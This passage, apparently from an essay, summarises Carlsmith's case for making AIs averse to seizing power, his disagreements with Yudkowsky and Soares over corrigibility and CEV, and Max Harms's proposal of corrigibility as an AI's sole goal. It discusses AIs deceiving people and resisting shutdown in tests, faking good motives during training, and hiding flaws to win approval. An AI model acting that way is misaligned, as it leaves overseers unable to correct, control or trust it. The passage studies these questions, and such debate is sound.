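- how averse it is to the rogue actions themselves
- how much it wants to avoid the consequences of trying and failing
- how much it wants the power it would gain if it succeeded

Alien long-term goals are dangerous because they can give an AI a strong motive to seize power. Carlsmith would rather avoid giving AIs such goals, except where safe instruction-following requires them, and put most of the effort into making AIs averse to seizing power. He thinks this leaves more room for error. A program that recognises pictures of cats can make mistakes no human would make, especially on images doctored to fool it, and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be very strange, as long as it refuses on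 every dangerous occasion it actually meets.

Carlsmith also questions the comparison with natural selection. Evolution couldn't have given early humans the goal of passing on their genes, because they had no concept of genes, but a language model learns early in its training what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". This knowledge makes training more likely to build the AI's motives out of those concepts, though he acknowledges that knowing what honesty is doesn't make an AI care about it.

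He complains that pessimists count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easier than they feared. By the time he wrote, AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but he thought mostly for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. He hadn't yet seen worrying cases of AIs going rogue to pursue alien long-term goals, though he warned that this could change fast.

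### Where Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree

Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree with him that corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than a sovereign. Unlike him, they think corrigible AI will fail as well.

Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky uses "corrigible" in item 24 for almost any powerful AI that is safe despite having imperfect values, while people often use it more narrowly for an AI that accepts shutdown and correction. An AI could be safe in the first sense without accepting shutdown. Humans have different values and generally resist both death and brainwashing, yet at present they aren't trying to kill everyone else. So an argument that AIs will resist shutdown doesn't by itself show that every AI with imperfect values will try to kill people. Carlsmith wants his AIs to accept shutdown too, but the distinction means Yudkowsky has to rule out more possibilities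 than the arithmetic example covers.

They also seem to disagree about CEV as an ideal. Yudkowsky thinks the best outcome is an AI that takes control and does exactly what people would want on reflection, if anyone can build it perfectly. Carlsmith says that even an AI with perfect values would be going rogue in his sense, because humans would lose control and the future would merely happen to turn out well. He doesn't think a perfectly benevolent AI dictator is clearly ideal, and would rather have humans decide, with safe superintelligent help, which AIs, if any, should become sovereigns. A defender of CEV could answer that the AI is meant to step aside if people's extrapolated wishes are against being governed this way. But the AI would still take control before finding out whether people would have agreed.

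*What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets a more ambitious goal than the 2022 list does. Carlsmith wants more than an AGI that can do something impressive with a strawberry and has less than a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he doesn't ask for confidence that the solution would work for the most intelligent AI that physics allows.

He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that good behaviour so far is weak evidence about the situations that matter most, and the list of lethalities explains why they might think so. Until an AI is capable enough to overpower its makers, it may refuse to go rogue partly because it would lose. Developers can stage opportunities to take over for weaker AIs and train them to refuse, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce a patchwork of local fixes that a superintelligence would break through.

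Carlsmith concedes that developers will still have to get this right on the first attempt that matters. He also concedes that an AI may fake good motives during training, or keep some long-term goal and look for the nearest way to reach it that its prohibitions don't cover. He thinks strange motives make these problems harder because people will be less able to predict what the AI will refuse to do. Relying on smarter-than-human AIs of this sort seems to him "extremely dangerous", and he wants people who do rely on them to move to a safer arrangement quickly.

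Much therefore depends on how capable the AIs need to be. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability, which could do a lot of useful work, including research on making their successors safe. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI weak enough to be safe could do anything that would stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Carlsmith has the better argument on whether a safe AI needs the right long-term values, because an AI that reliably refused to seize power would be safe without them. But he hasn't shown that AIs will reliably refuse, and intermediate AIs will help only if they finish their work before somebody builds a much stronger one.

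### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends a version of the corrigible route in which developers make corrigibility the AI's only goal. MIRI's earlier work had tried to add corrigibility to an AI that also had other goals.

This changes the coffee example. An AI that wants to deliver coffee loses something when its operators switch it off, so they have to find a way to stop it from minding. If it wants only to be correctable, it delivers coffee because they asked, and it loses nothing by switching off when they ask for that. In Yudkowsky's arithmetic example, the wrong sum is wrong because it contradicts all the others, but if corrigibility is all the AI wants, there is no other goal for it to contradict.

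But developers still have to get that goal into the AI, and most of Yudkowsky's objections to teaching CEV apply here too. Training might produce an AI that wants its operators to look as if they are in control, or one that wants them to press the approval button. Harms hopes an AI with nearly the right goal would help its operators find and fix its flaws. That is plausible if the AI wants them to understand it and has only slightly misjudged what this involves, but much less plausible if it wants their approval, because then it has a reason to hide the flaws.

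A perfectly corrigible AI would also have no objection of its own to a terrible order, so Harms's proposal has the same moral hazard as a task AGI even if it works as intended.
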